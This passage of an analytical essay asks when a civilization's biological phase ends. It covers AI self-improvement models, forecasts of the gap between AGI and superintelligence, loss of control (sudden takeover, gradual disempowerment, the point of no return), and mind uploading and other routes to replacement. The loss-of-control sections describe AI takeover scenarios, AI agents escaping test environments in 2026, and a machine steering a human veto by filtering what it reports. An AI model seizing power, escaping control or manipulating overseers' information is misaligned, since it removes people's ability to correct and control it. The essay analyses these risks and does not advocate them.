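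Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on whether the AI's judgement improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Lifland describes this with two numbers, m and β. Software efficiency is the capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Each tenfold rise in it improves the AI's judgement enough to multiply research effort by 10<sup>m</sup>. Each further tenfold rise requires 10<sup>β</sup> times as much accumulated research, because the easier ideas have already been found.

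Suppose that research effort doubles. Software efficiency must have risen by a factor of 2<sup>1/m</sup>, and accumulated research by a factor of 2<sup>β/m</sup>. The next doubling then takes 2<sup>β/m</sup> times as much work as the one before, and the AI does that work at twice the speed. Its length, as a multiple of the previous doubling's length, is

$$q = \frac{2^{\beta/m}}{2} = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

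If m is larger than β, q is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If m is smaller, each takes longer.

With the December 2025 model's median values, q is about 1.2, so each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better judgement were the only source of progress. The uncertainty is large, and q was below 1 in 38% of the simulations. The group's previous model, which accompanied its *AI 2027* scenario, had a q of about 0.7.

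If the first doubling takes a year, for example, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 3.2 years when q is 0.7 and 26 years when q is 1.2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, imagined in 1996 that computing speed would double after two years, then after one, then after six months. Here q is 0.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although physical limits would intervene first. The full model is usually faster than this arithmetic suggests for a given q, because the company also keeps acquiring computing power. If the explosion fizzles, the model can still reach superintelligence, but only once more chips are available.

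Work that AI can't do is another bottleneck. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Automating half of the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast, so the last few tasks matter more than all the others. Kwa estimates that between 25% and 50% of the work was automated in January 2026, and his median date for 99% is around 2032. He deliberately assumes that AI never reaches 100%. His model does not cover the transition to superintelligence, but the same bottleneck would slow that transition for as long as any essential step still needed a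 person.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a delay that the model had left out. A better training method has no effect until somebody trains a new AI with it, and training takes time. Including those training runs made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters also added a 25% chance that takeoff must take at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. The group now states that its forecasts assume development at the fastest technically feasible pace, so they leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

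All of these models rest partly on guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model's takeoff forecast less than its date for automated coding, and that he didn't trust that date that much either.

### Estimates of the gap

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers on how long superintelligence would take to arrive once machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years.

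On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021) asked the public a similar question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. In October 2025 the median forecast was 32.6 months, from 332 people. The question starts from "weak" AGI, a much lower bar than most definitions of human-level AI, so part of the wait for superintelligence may pass before machines match people across the board. The spread is more informative than the median. In July 2025, when the median was 29.9 months, forecasters put a quarter of the probability below about 8 months and a quarter above ten years, including 12% above 50 years.

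In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. With his settings, the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model ignores the possibility that AI will also speed up chip design and manufacturing. In the AXRP interview, he gives a median of two years, with a 20% chance of about ten years or more. The August 2026 change to the model implies a slower start, although he still expects a faster takeoff than the model does.

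These figures can't be averaged, because an automated coder, a weak AGI and a machine that can do most professions are different milestones that may arrive years apart. An AI that replaces programmers might not be able to do the work of a nurse or a judge. Lifland's gap therefore begins before human-level AI in the usual sense, and only the last part of it is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

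Subtracting one median forecast date from another doesn't give the median gap either. In the interview, Lifland's median dates are 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that dominates top experts, but his median gap between them is only about 1.25 years. For example, suppose the coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and the better AI follows one, four or one years later, respectively. The median dates are then 2032 and 2036, four years apart, but the median gap is one year. Long delays in a minority of futures can push back the later median date without changing the median gap.

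Combining dates from different forecasters is even worse. Lifland's median for superintelligence in that interview is 2036, 14 years before the date the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for human-level AI. Taken literally, the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be negative. Since the interview, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has also brought Lifland's median for the automated coder forward from early 2032 to mid-2030.

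### What the gap adds to the biological phase

If human-level AI arrives in 2050, a biological phase that began in 1900 lasts 150 years. If the phase instead ends with superintelligence 32.6 months later, it lasts about 153 years, an increase of less than 2%. Even the 30-year gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey would add only a fifth. For most of the published forecasts, the choice between these two end points makes very little difference to the short-window argument.

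Takeoff could instead stall if returns diminish, as McDermott suggested, or if an essential part of the research proves hard to automate. If the Metaculus forecasters who expected a gap of more than 50 years between human-level AI and superintelligence are right, the biological phase would last at least a third longer, with no upper limit.

People could also delay superintelligence on purpose. *AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China agree to delay it from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize an interview with Kokotajlo, development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. If researchers still can't make a superintelligence safe, the pause can continue indefinitely. AI Futures Project puts the chance of this or something like it at between 5% and 20%. If a civilization kept up such a pause, its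 biological phase would not end by this standard.

A civilization could become postbiological even if none of its machines were superintelligent. In one scenario, the number of expert-level AIs doubles once or twice a year. A population of one million that doubles every year passes eight billion, roughly the number of people alive today, in 13 years. Most of the intelligence on such a planet would then be artificial.

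## The loss of control by biological beings

Unlike human-level AI and superintelligence, which are defined by what machines can do, loss of control is about who has power. An employer can hire people far cleverer than herself and still decide what they work on, and biological beings might likewise direct machines more intelligent than themselves. By this standard, the biological phase ends only when biological beings have lost control of their civilization and cannot regain it.

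### Delegation, lost vetoes and permanent loss

People use "loss of control" for at least three situations. In the first, delegation, machines make most of the decisions but people can still overrule them. In the second, people lose this veto but might regain it. In the third, they lose it permanently. An airline captain who switches on the autopilot has delegated the flying but can take back the controls at any moment. A captain locked out of the cockpit has lost the veto, and the loss is permanent if nobody can ever open the door.

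Delegation makes a poor end point because it depends on how one counts decisions. Computers already rank search results, filter email and trade shares, so they may make more decisions than people do, but few of those decisions matter much. Losing the veto is more serious, but people might win it back. If machines ruled for fifty years and people then removed them, biological beings would be in charge again. A permanent loss of control is the best end point of the three because it rules out such a return. It is also the hardest to observe, because one would have to know that biological beings will never regain control.

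Published definitions are less strict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and uses the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" to classify incidents. The difference also matters for dating the loss of control, because a later generation might choose to regain control even if doing so were "extremely costly". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is looser still, requiring only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", since a path might exist that nobody has found yet.

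These definitions are about control of AI systems, which is different from control of the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers often blur the two and imply that losing the first leads to losing the second, without always explaining how. People could lose control of an AI system without losing control of their civilization, since a rogue program that nobody can delete might do little harm. Conversely, every AI might obey its owner while people as a whole lose their influence over the civilization's direction.

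### Sudden takeover

In the best-known scenario, AI systems seize power against people's wishes, perhaps quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this requires that the systems are capable of undermining human control, that they tend to use that capability, and that people have deployed them where they have the opportunity. In February 2026 the report described early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible. AI has improved a lot since then. Experts disagree about the risk, and some think that AI will never become capable enough or that people would detect dangerous behaviour in time to stop it.

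Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway, whose 1966 book contains an early form of the argument for machine aliens, wrote in a passage quoted by Dick that a society that develops highly intelligent machines "must resign itself to being completely dominated and controlled by automata". They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping its machines clearly less intelligent than their makers and regularly destroying the machines or wiping their memories.

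If MacGowan and Ordway were right, loss of control would closely follow human-level AI, and it would matter little which of the two ended the biological phase. But their claim assumes that greater intelligence always brings power. By contrast, Dick recounts that the physicist Frank Tipler argued that aliens, if they existed, would colonize the Galaxy with self-reproducing machines about as intelligent as humans but still under the control of a biological species. Nobody has observed either kind of civilization, so the choice between these views depends on arguments about how machines would gain power and whether their makers could stop them.

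### Gradual disempowerment

A civilization could also lose control without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also have influence because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. If machines replace people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI tries to seize power.

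In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. AI that did nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply would break these links. Competition would also push companies to let AI make their decisions, since a company that required human approval would fall behind its rivals. The change might look like prosperity at first. In a simplified model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything.

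Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state. Even dictators have needed people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse orders or let a revolt succeed, a check that automated forces would weaken.

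Cultures have depended on people too, because ideas needed human minds to survive and spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of a culture, an ideology that harms people could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar persona in models from other companies.

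Using one of these systems to correct another could weaken people's control further. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. This would give the government economic power over citizens at a time when it had less reason to listen to them.

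Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute kind, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because machines can put these resources to more profitable use. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of making and sharing their art than before but are marginal within modern states. A civilization could therefore lose control during what its members experience as a golden age, so living standards are a poor guide to when the loss occurs.

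"Gradual" disempowerment can still be fast by historical standards. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares the word to "slow" in "slow takeoff", which can mean just a few years.

### Objections and replies

The most important objection for dating the biological phase is that some people would keep their power. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that people would still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners. If AIs do earn wages, the supply of AI workers can grow so quickly that their pay might fall to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment,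 is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Rule by a few billionaires with machine armies would not end the biological phase under this standard, because the billionaires are biological, although to most people it might feel much like rule by machines.

One reply is that owners don't always stay in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, cites the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Property also needs a state to protect it, and people who could no longer earn wages would struggle to rebuild their wealth if they lost it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author says that the assumption about AI rights is most likely to break down first. If AIs could own property, they could keep what they earned,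 and the human share of wealth could shrink.

A critic in the same discussion asks for a simple story in which every step is plausible. The critic wants to know how shareholders lose their purchasing power, and why no politician wins an election by promising to stop the economy from building gold statues of AI gods while people starve. Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures in detail but don't tell a complete story of this kind, so it is hard to judge how strong the pressures would have to be.

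Another objection is that faithful AI assistants would solve the problem. A person who feared losing power could ask an assistant what was going to happen and what to do about it. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, by a co-author of the paper, answers with the example of several small states in an arms race, each faithfully represented by a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats, while the states with weaker diplomats refuse any deal that could leave them powerless later. The article treats the outcome as uncertain and says it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Davidson is more hopeful, because only a few governments and companies would need to agree and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

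The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Fear of advanced AI might cause political upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. It doesn't show that people would keep control, however, because conflict can speed up a technology as well as slow it down. War sped up the development of nuclear weapons in Jedlička's own example, the Manhattan Project, which built the first ones.

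Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it much better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them. This argument holds only if they notice the problem while they can still act.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the one after which it is too late to change course. He calls it the point of no return and defines it as the day when people who work on reducing the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. It could come years before any AI holds political power. He gives three examples:

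- A company has a superhuman AI under lock and key, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Rivals are about to build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AIs have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than safety research. They make so much money that any attempt to slow down meets too much political opposition.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but propaganda has divided society so badly that neither governments nor AI developers will take warnings seriously.

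Nothing visible has to change on the day biological beings lose control. Elections can still take place, and people can still run the army. Historians might identify the date decades later, but they would have to judge whether a better effort in some earlier year would have worked, which nobody can test.

Control may not be lost on a single day. Kokotajlo allows that influence might disappear gradually over several years, or that the process might already have begun. The date of the point of no return then depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that people's chance of keeping control by doing their best from a given date onward falls steadily from 100% in 2030 to zero in 2050. The point of no return would be 2040 if it is set where the chance drops below 50%, and 2048 if it is set at 10%.

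The point of no return can also come before biological beings lose control. In the propaganda example, people still run everything, though badly. They could change course if they agreed to, but they won't agree. The civilization has not yet handed power to machines, even if it is now bound to do so. It seems better to treat the point of no return as the moment when the end of the biological phase becomes unavoidable, and to count the years between then and the loss of control as part of that phase.

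### Hard cases

If a superintelligence ran a planet but always obeyed a human veto, the biological phase would never end by this standard, even if the machine made nearly every decision. But the veto has to work in practice. If people know only what the machine tells them, they can't tell when to use the veto, and the machine in effect controls it by choosing what to report. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might need still more AI to review what the first AI did.

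People might also have a legal veto that would be too harmful to use. British monarchs still have to approve every Act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. A parliament with the right to switch off the machines that run its country's farms and power stations might be in a similar position, because using that right would cause a famine. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an extremely high cost can be enough for control to count as lost. If the loss has to be permanent, the answer depends on whether people could become less dependent on the machines. A society that could train farmers and engineers over thirty years and then switch the machines off has not lost control for good, unless the machines could prevent the training.

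A benevolent machine ruler is easier to classify, because this end point is defined by power, not welfare. People are still in control if the ruler would step down whenever they asked, but not if it would do so only when it judged this to be good for them, even if they are happy and an earlier generation voted for the arrangement. Giving up control may still be the right choice. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

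When AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, their operators temporarily lost control of them. People could still shut the agents down, so these local, reversible failures did not end the biological phase of civilization.

### How likely it is, and when

The best-known figures come from a survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues carried out in October 2023. They put three versions of a question to different groups. One group estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Depending on the version, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability above 10%.

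Of the respondents asked about AI advances in general, 47% gave the outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. The difference is small and is between different groups of people, but it suggests that the figures are rough impressions.

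Other answers suggest less worry about machines taking power. Grace and colleagues asked how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some leading AI systems in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize the question about extinction and disempowerment. They say asking it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability reveals little about how uncertain they are or how much their concerns differ. In their own survey, which collected 4,260 usable responses in summer 2024, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%.

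The criticism is fair when it comes to forecasting, since expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert on the future of governments. But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment and still worry most about fraud or misinformation, which are already happening.

The question has two further problems as a measure of this end point. It combines disempowerment with extinction, which could also lead to the replacement of biological minds. It also covers only disempowerment as severe as extinction, which leaves out the benevolent ruler and any other comfortable loss of power. The chance of losing control in the sense used here could therefore be higher than the survey results indicate.

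Dated forecasts of loss of control are rare. Kulveit and colleagues quote one from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to its extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. Counted from 1900, the biological phase would then last 130 to 140 years. This is one person's estimate, and it is far more pessimistic than the typical answer in the survey.

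Loss of control might also never happen. Human-level AI may be only a matter of time if research continues, but building capable machines does not guarantee that their makers will lose control of them. Most of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey thought that permanent and severe disempowerment would probably never happen. If a civilization's members keep control for as long as the civilization can be detected, B equals L and M is zero, however intelligent its machines become.

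## The replacement of biological minds

A civilization can lose control of its future while billions of its founders are still alive. Full replacement is the strictest of the four end points, because the biological phase then continues until no biological minds remain. But people also talk of machines replacing us when they have much earlier events in mind, so it helps to separate four thresholds:

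1. The first non-biological mind exists.
2. Non-biological minds outnumber biological ones.
3. Machines do more than half of the civilization's total thinking.
4. The last biological mind dies.

Only the fourth is full replacement, and the other three can pass without anybody dying. Outnumbering people is not the same as replacing them. Chickens, for example, already outnumber people by about three to one without having replaced them.

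The second threshold could follow the first quickly. The earlier example began with a million AIs, whose number doubled every year. If there are only 10,000 at the start, the number of doublings they need to catch up with 8 billion people is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000}\right) \approx 19.6$$

so machines are in the majority after about 20 years. If their number doubles only every five years, it takes about 98.

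The third threshold may come before the second. If each machine does as much thinking as a thousand people, 8 million machines are enough to match 8 billion people, and there are that many after about ten years of annual doubling. If one enormous machine does most of the thinking, the civilization passes the third threshold and may never pass the second. Machine minds are also hard to count, because a program running in a million identical copies could be one mind or a million.

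Thinking is also hard to measure. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest kind of digital neuron would take about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. A machine with a different design might do the same thinking with far fewer. If it needed 10,000 times fewer, machines would be doing most of the thinking about 13 doublings earlier.

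The best-known date for replacement, 2045, is actually a date for the third threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose that year for the "singularity" because he expected the machine intelligence created in it to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He also expected people to merge with their machines, so he was not predicting that humanity would disappear in 2045.

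### Uploading

Uploading means copying the functional organisation of a brain into a computer so that the copy thinks as the original did. The roboticist Hans Moravec described one way to do this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient switch back and forth between the tissue and the program. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty, and the mind, now running as a program, moves into a new body.

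Nobody can do anything like this yet. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation of a brain from a simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Only an emulation would be an upload in Moravec's sense. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

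Building a brain emulation takes a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model that fits both. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for a tiny worm and for the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. As of the 2025 assessment, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. A map of the whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

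Recordings of neural activity are further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling individual neurons apart. Even for the worm, which has about 300 neurons, the record is roughly half. Zanichelli and colleagues think a complete recording of a human brain is out of reach for current or near-future technology. Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which is an unsolved problem even in small animals.

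Computing power is less of an obstacle. A team at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, at about a hundredth of normal speed. But it had to estimate the wiring from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells, so the model resembles a human brain mainly in size.

A dispute in March 2026 showed that claims of success in brain emulation need checking. The company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and a video of the virtual insect drew millions of views. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

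Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A published review of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, explains that the network learned to imitate a fly through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a fly's mind has been uploaded, since a network with a worm's wiring can produce it too.

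A better test uses an untrained network. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple digital neurons, with settings taken unchanged from an earlier model. Inside a simulated body, the network steered around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. It reached only 18% when they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, so the real wiring clearly matters.

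The connectome also leaves a lot out. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function in living flies is known, and only seven behaved as they do in the animal. In the escape response, the signal reached the neuron that triggers take-off but not the next motor neuron, because in a real fly the two also have an electrical junction, which the connectome doesn't record. An odour activated 68% of the cells in a brain area used for learning about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value. They knew what to correct because other scientists had studied living flies for decades, but nobody has comparable measurements for most of the human brain.

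Schons, who led the 2025 assessment, expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s if things go well, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends the range to the late 2090s. AI has already cut the human labour needed to check traced neurons by a factor of about 80, but Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process nearly as much, because many slow steps involve handling tissue. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise gives "a few decades".

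A Stanford project announced in November 2026 aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from five years of new data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung took the most pessimistic view, arguing that an upload might have to include every atom of the brain. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* quotes his conclusion that the computing power would then be "completely out of the question" unless our descendants survive for galactic timescales.

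The first successful human emulations would not replace anyone. Schons expects them to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic minds and not copies of particular people. If no earlier AI counts as a mind, such an emulation could pass the first threshold without changing the number of biological minds.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world in which emulated people, or "ems", copy themselves freely and do nearly all the work. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a biological person, so an era of one or two calendar years feels like a millennium or more to the ems. They easily pass the second and third thresholds, but biological people still exist, retired and living on their investments away from the em cities.

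Uploading could replace all biological minds if everyone did it. Today's detailed mapping methods require a dead brain, which researchers preserve and usually cut into very thin slices, so each upload made this way would remove a biological mind as well as add a digital one. But the biological phase would continue if even one healthy person refused.

### Half a prosthetic brain

Replacement could also happen inside living people, one part of the brain at a time. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing all of them over 30 years would mean replacing about 90 every second, and no single second would look like the end of a biological mind.

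Whether a person with half a prosthetic brain is biological depends on the rule:

- **Any artificial part.** This is Chalmers's rule for implants that take part in thinking. Full replacement would then be complete once everybody had such an implant, which could take a single generation.
- **The majority.** The person changes category when more than half of the brain, or of its work, is artificial. A person with exactly half is on the line.
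- **Dependence.** The person stays biological for as long as the mind needs living tissue to keep running.

The dependence rule suits this end point best. Full replacement is supposed to mean that no biological minds remain, and someone who would stop thinking if their neurons died is still biological in an important sense. Under this rule, a person whose brain is half prosthetic counts as biological, and so does a person with only 5% of their neurons left, if their mind can't function without them.

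People who replace part of their brain with chips might have a reason to replace the rest. An interviewee in How We Get To Next's *Would you like to be uploaded to a computer when you die* points out that neurons can fire at most 100 to 1,000 times a second, far more slowly than a transistor switches, so any biological part slows down the rest. By Amdahl's law, if living tissue accounts for half the time a thought takes, even infinitely fast chips can only double its speed. Competition with faster minds could push people to replace their last neurons, although someone content to think at the old speed would have no such reason.

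### Machines made of living tissue

Biological tissue can also replace parts of a brain. *Scientists replace mouse cortex with human brain tissue to study neurological disorders* (Dolan, 2026) describes mice in which lab-grown human tissue took the place of the cortex and formed working circuits. The mice lost a large part of their original brains, but their brains are still fully biological.

Other laboratories keep human brain tissue alive outside the body. In *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, Tangermann (2026) reports on brain organoids, small clumps of tissue that scientists grew for five years to study ageing, not to compute. A civilization could use such tissue as computer hardware, perhaps because it needs little energy.

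The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses cases like this in her essay *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020, first published in 2016). She prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the line between biological and synthetic isn't sharp. In her view, a creature that became superintelligent through purely biological enhancement would be postbiological, although many people wouldn't call it an AI. She also mentions a vast computer that could be built entirely from biological materials.

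Schneider classifies minds by how far they have moved beyond their evolved form, whereas full replacement, as defined here, depends on their substrate. If a civilization's founders died out and left behind thinking computers made of neurons, those computers would be postbiological in Schneider's usage, but full replacement would not have occurred. Substrate is the better test for the short-window argument, which relies on machines being hardier than living things, because computers made of living neurons would still need food, oxygen and warmth.

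### Fewer births

Biological minds could also disappear without anyone uploading or dying early. If people stopped having children and medicine did not extend life, the last person would die within about 120 years, close to the longest lifespan on record. This is the quickest peaceful route that requires no new technology.

A slow decline takes far longer. If a population of N people shrinks at a steady rate r, the time until one person is left is

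$$t = \frac{\ln N}{r}$$

A population of 8 billion that declines by 1% a year would fall to one person in ln(8,000,000,000) / 0.01, or about 2,280 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 22,800 years. In a population with low death rates and about 30 years between generations, these rates correspond to averages of roughly 1.5 and 2.0 children per woman, so a difference of half a child per woman changes the result by about 20,000 years.

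The formula becomes unreliable when the population is very small. In the faster case, the population is below 1,000 people for the last 690 years, and one epidemic or a few childless generations could wipe it out during that time. It would still take almost 1,600 years to become that small.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives everyone the same birth rate. Suppose one person in 10,000, or 800,000 people in total, belongs to a community that likes large families and grows by 1% a year, while everybody else declines by 1%. After about 460 years the two groups are the same size, at 80 million each, and the total population starts to rise. A voluntary decline therefore ends in full replacement only if no such community exists, or if its children keep leaving it. Machines could make full replacement more likely by offering better company than a family does, but they could also make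 children much easier to raise.

### Extinction

A catastrophe could kill every biological mind in far less than a century. It would count as replacement in the ordinary sense only if machines could carry on alone, generating power, making spare parts and repairing one another. If a war destroyed a civilization before its machines could do this, the biological phase would end and no machine phase would follow. In the terms used earlier, M would be zero, apart from any abandoned transmitters that kept running for a while.

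Moravec's title, *Mind Children*, expresses the hope that machines would be their makers' heirs, carrying on their culture as well as outliving them. The biological phase ends on the same date whether or not the makers left willingly, though the difference matters a great deal morally.

If people died out, whether biological minds had been fully replaced would also depend on which minds count. Crows and octopuses would still have minds of some kind, and evolution might produce another technological species in a few million years. It seems sensible to count only the kinds of minds that could run a civilization, because otherwise full replacement would require the death of every animal with a mind.

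Full replacement is not necessarily permanent. Machines that kept frozen embryos, or just a record of human DNA and the equipment to use it, might bring people back after a million years. A distant observer who saw only machines couldn't tell whether such a revival would happen.

### How long both kinds of mind could last

None of these routes requires biological minds to disappear soon after machines arrive. The astronomer Martin Rees pictures people remaining on Earth while machines spread through space, and Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury think some biology may remain even in a very advanced civilization. No biological and machine civilizations are known to have shared a planet for long, so the available comparisons are loose.

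One example is the meeting of Neanderthals and modern humans. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, the archaeologist Tom Higham and colleagues dated material from about 40 sites between Spain and Russia. They concluded that Neanderthals disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. So a species can survive for thousands of years after a successful rival arrives, even when both need the same land and food.

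The figure is for Europe as a whole, so the two groups didn't necessarily live side by side for all that time. They were also similar in ability and reproduced at about the same slow rate. Machines that double in number every year would be very different rivals. However, they might not need the same resources, because a machine that runs on sunlight in space has little use for hunting grounds.

The Neanderthal case also shows that it can be hard to say whether a replacement is complete. Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, and most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa have roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. If people merge with machines, biological minds could also be only partly replaced.

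The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott offered a more general estimate in *Nature* in 1993. He assumed that we are looking at our species at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95% chance that the moment falls somewhere in the middle 95% of the whole span. If it falls right at the start of that middle part, 2.5% of the span has passed and the future is 39 times as long as the past. If it falls right at the end, the future is one thirty-ninth as long. With 95% confidence,

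$$\frac{t_{past}}{39} < t_{future} < 39\,t_{past}$$

Gott assumed that our species was 200,000 years old, so he expected it to last about 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Even the lower figure is far longer than the few centuries in the short-window argument.

The estimate uses only the age of the species, so it ignores nuclear weapons, AI and medicine. It assumes that the present is a random moment, which anyone who thinks this is an unusual time has reason to reject. The result also depends on what one chooses to time. If the biological phase began with radio in 1900, it is about 126 years old, and the same formula gives it between 3 and 4,900 more years. This range includes both a takeover before 2030 and a coexistence as long as the Neanderthals'. Gott's method can therefore show that long survival isn't absurd, without showing that it is likely.

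### Whether unconscious machines would replace minds

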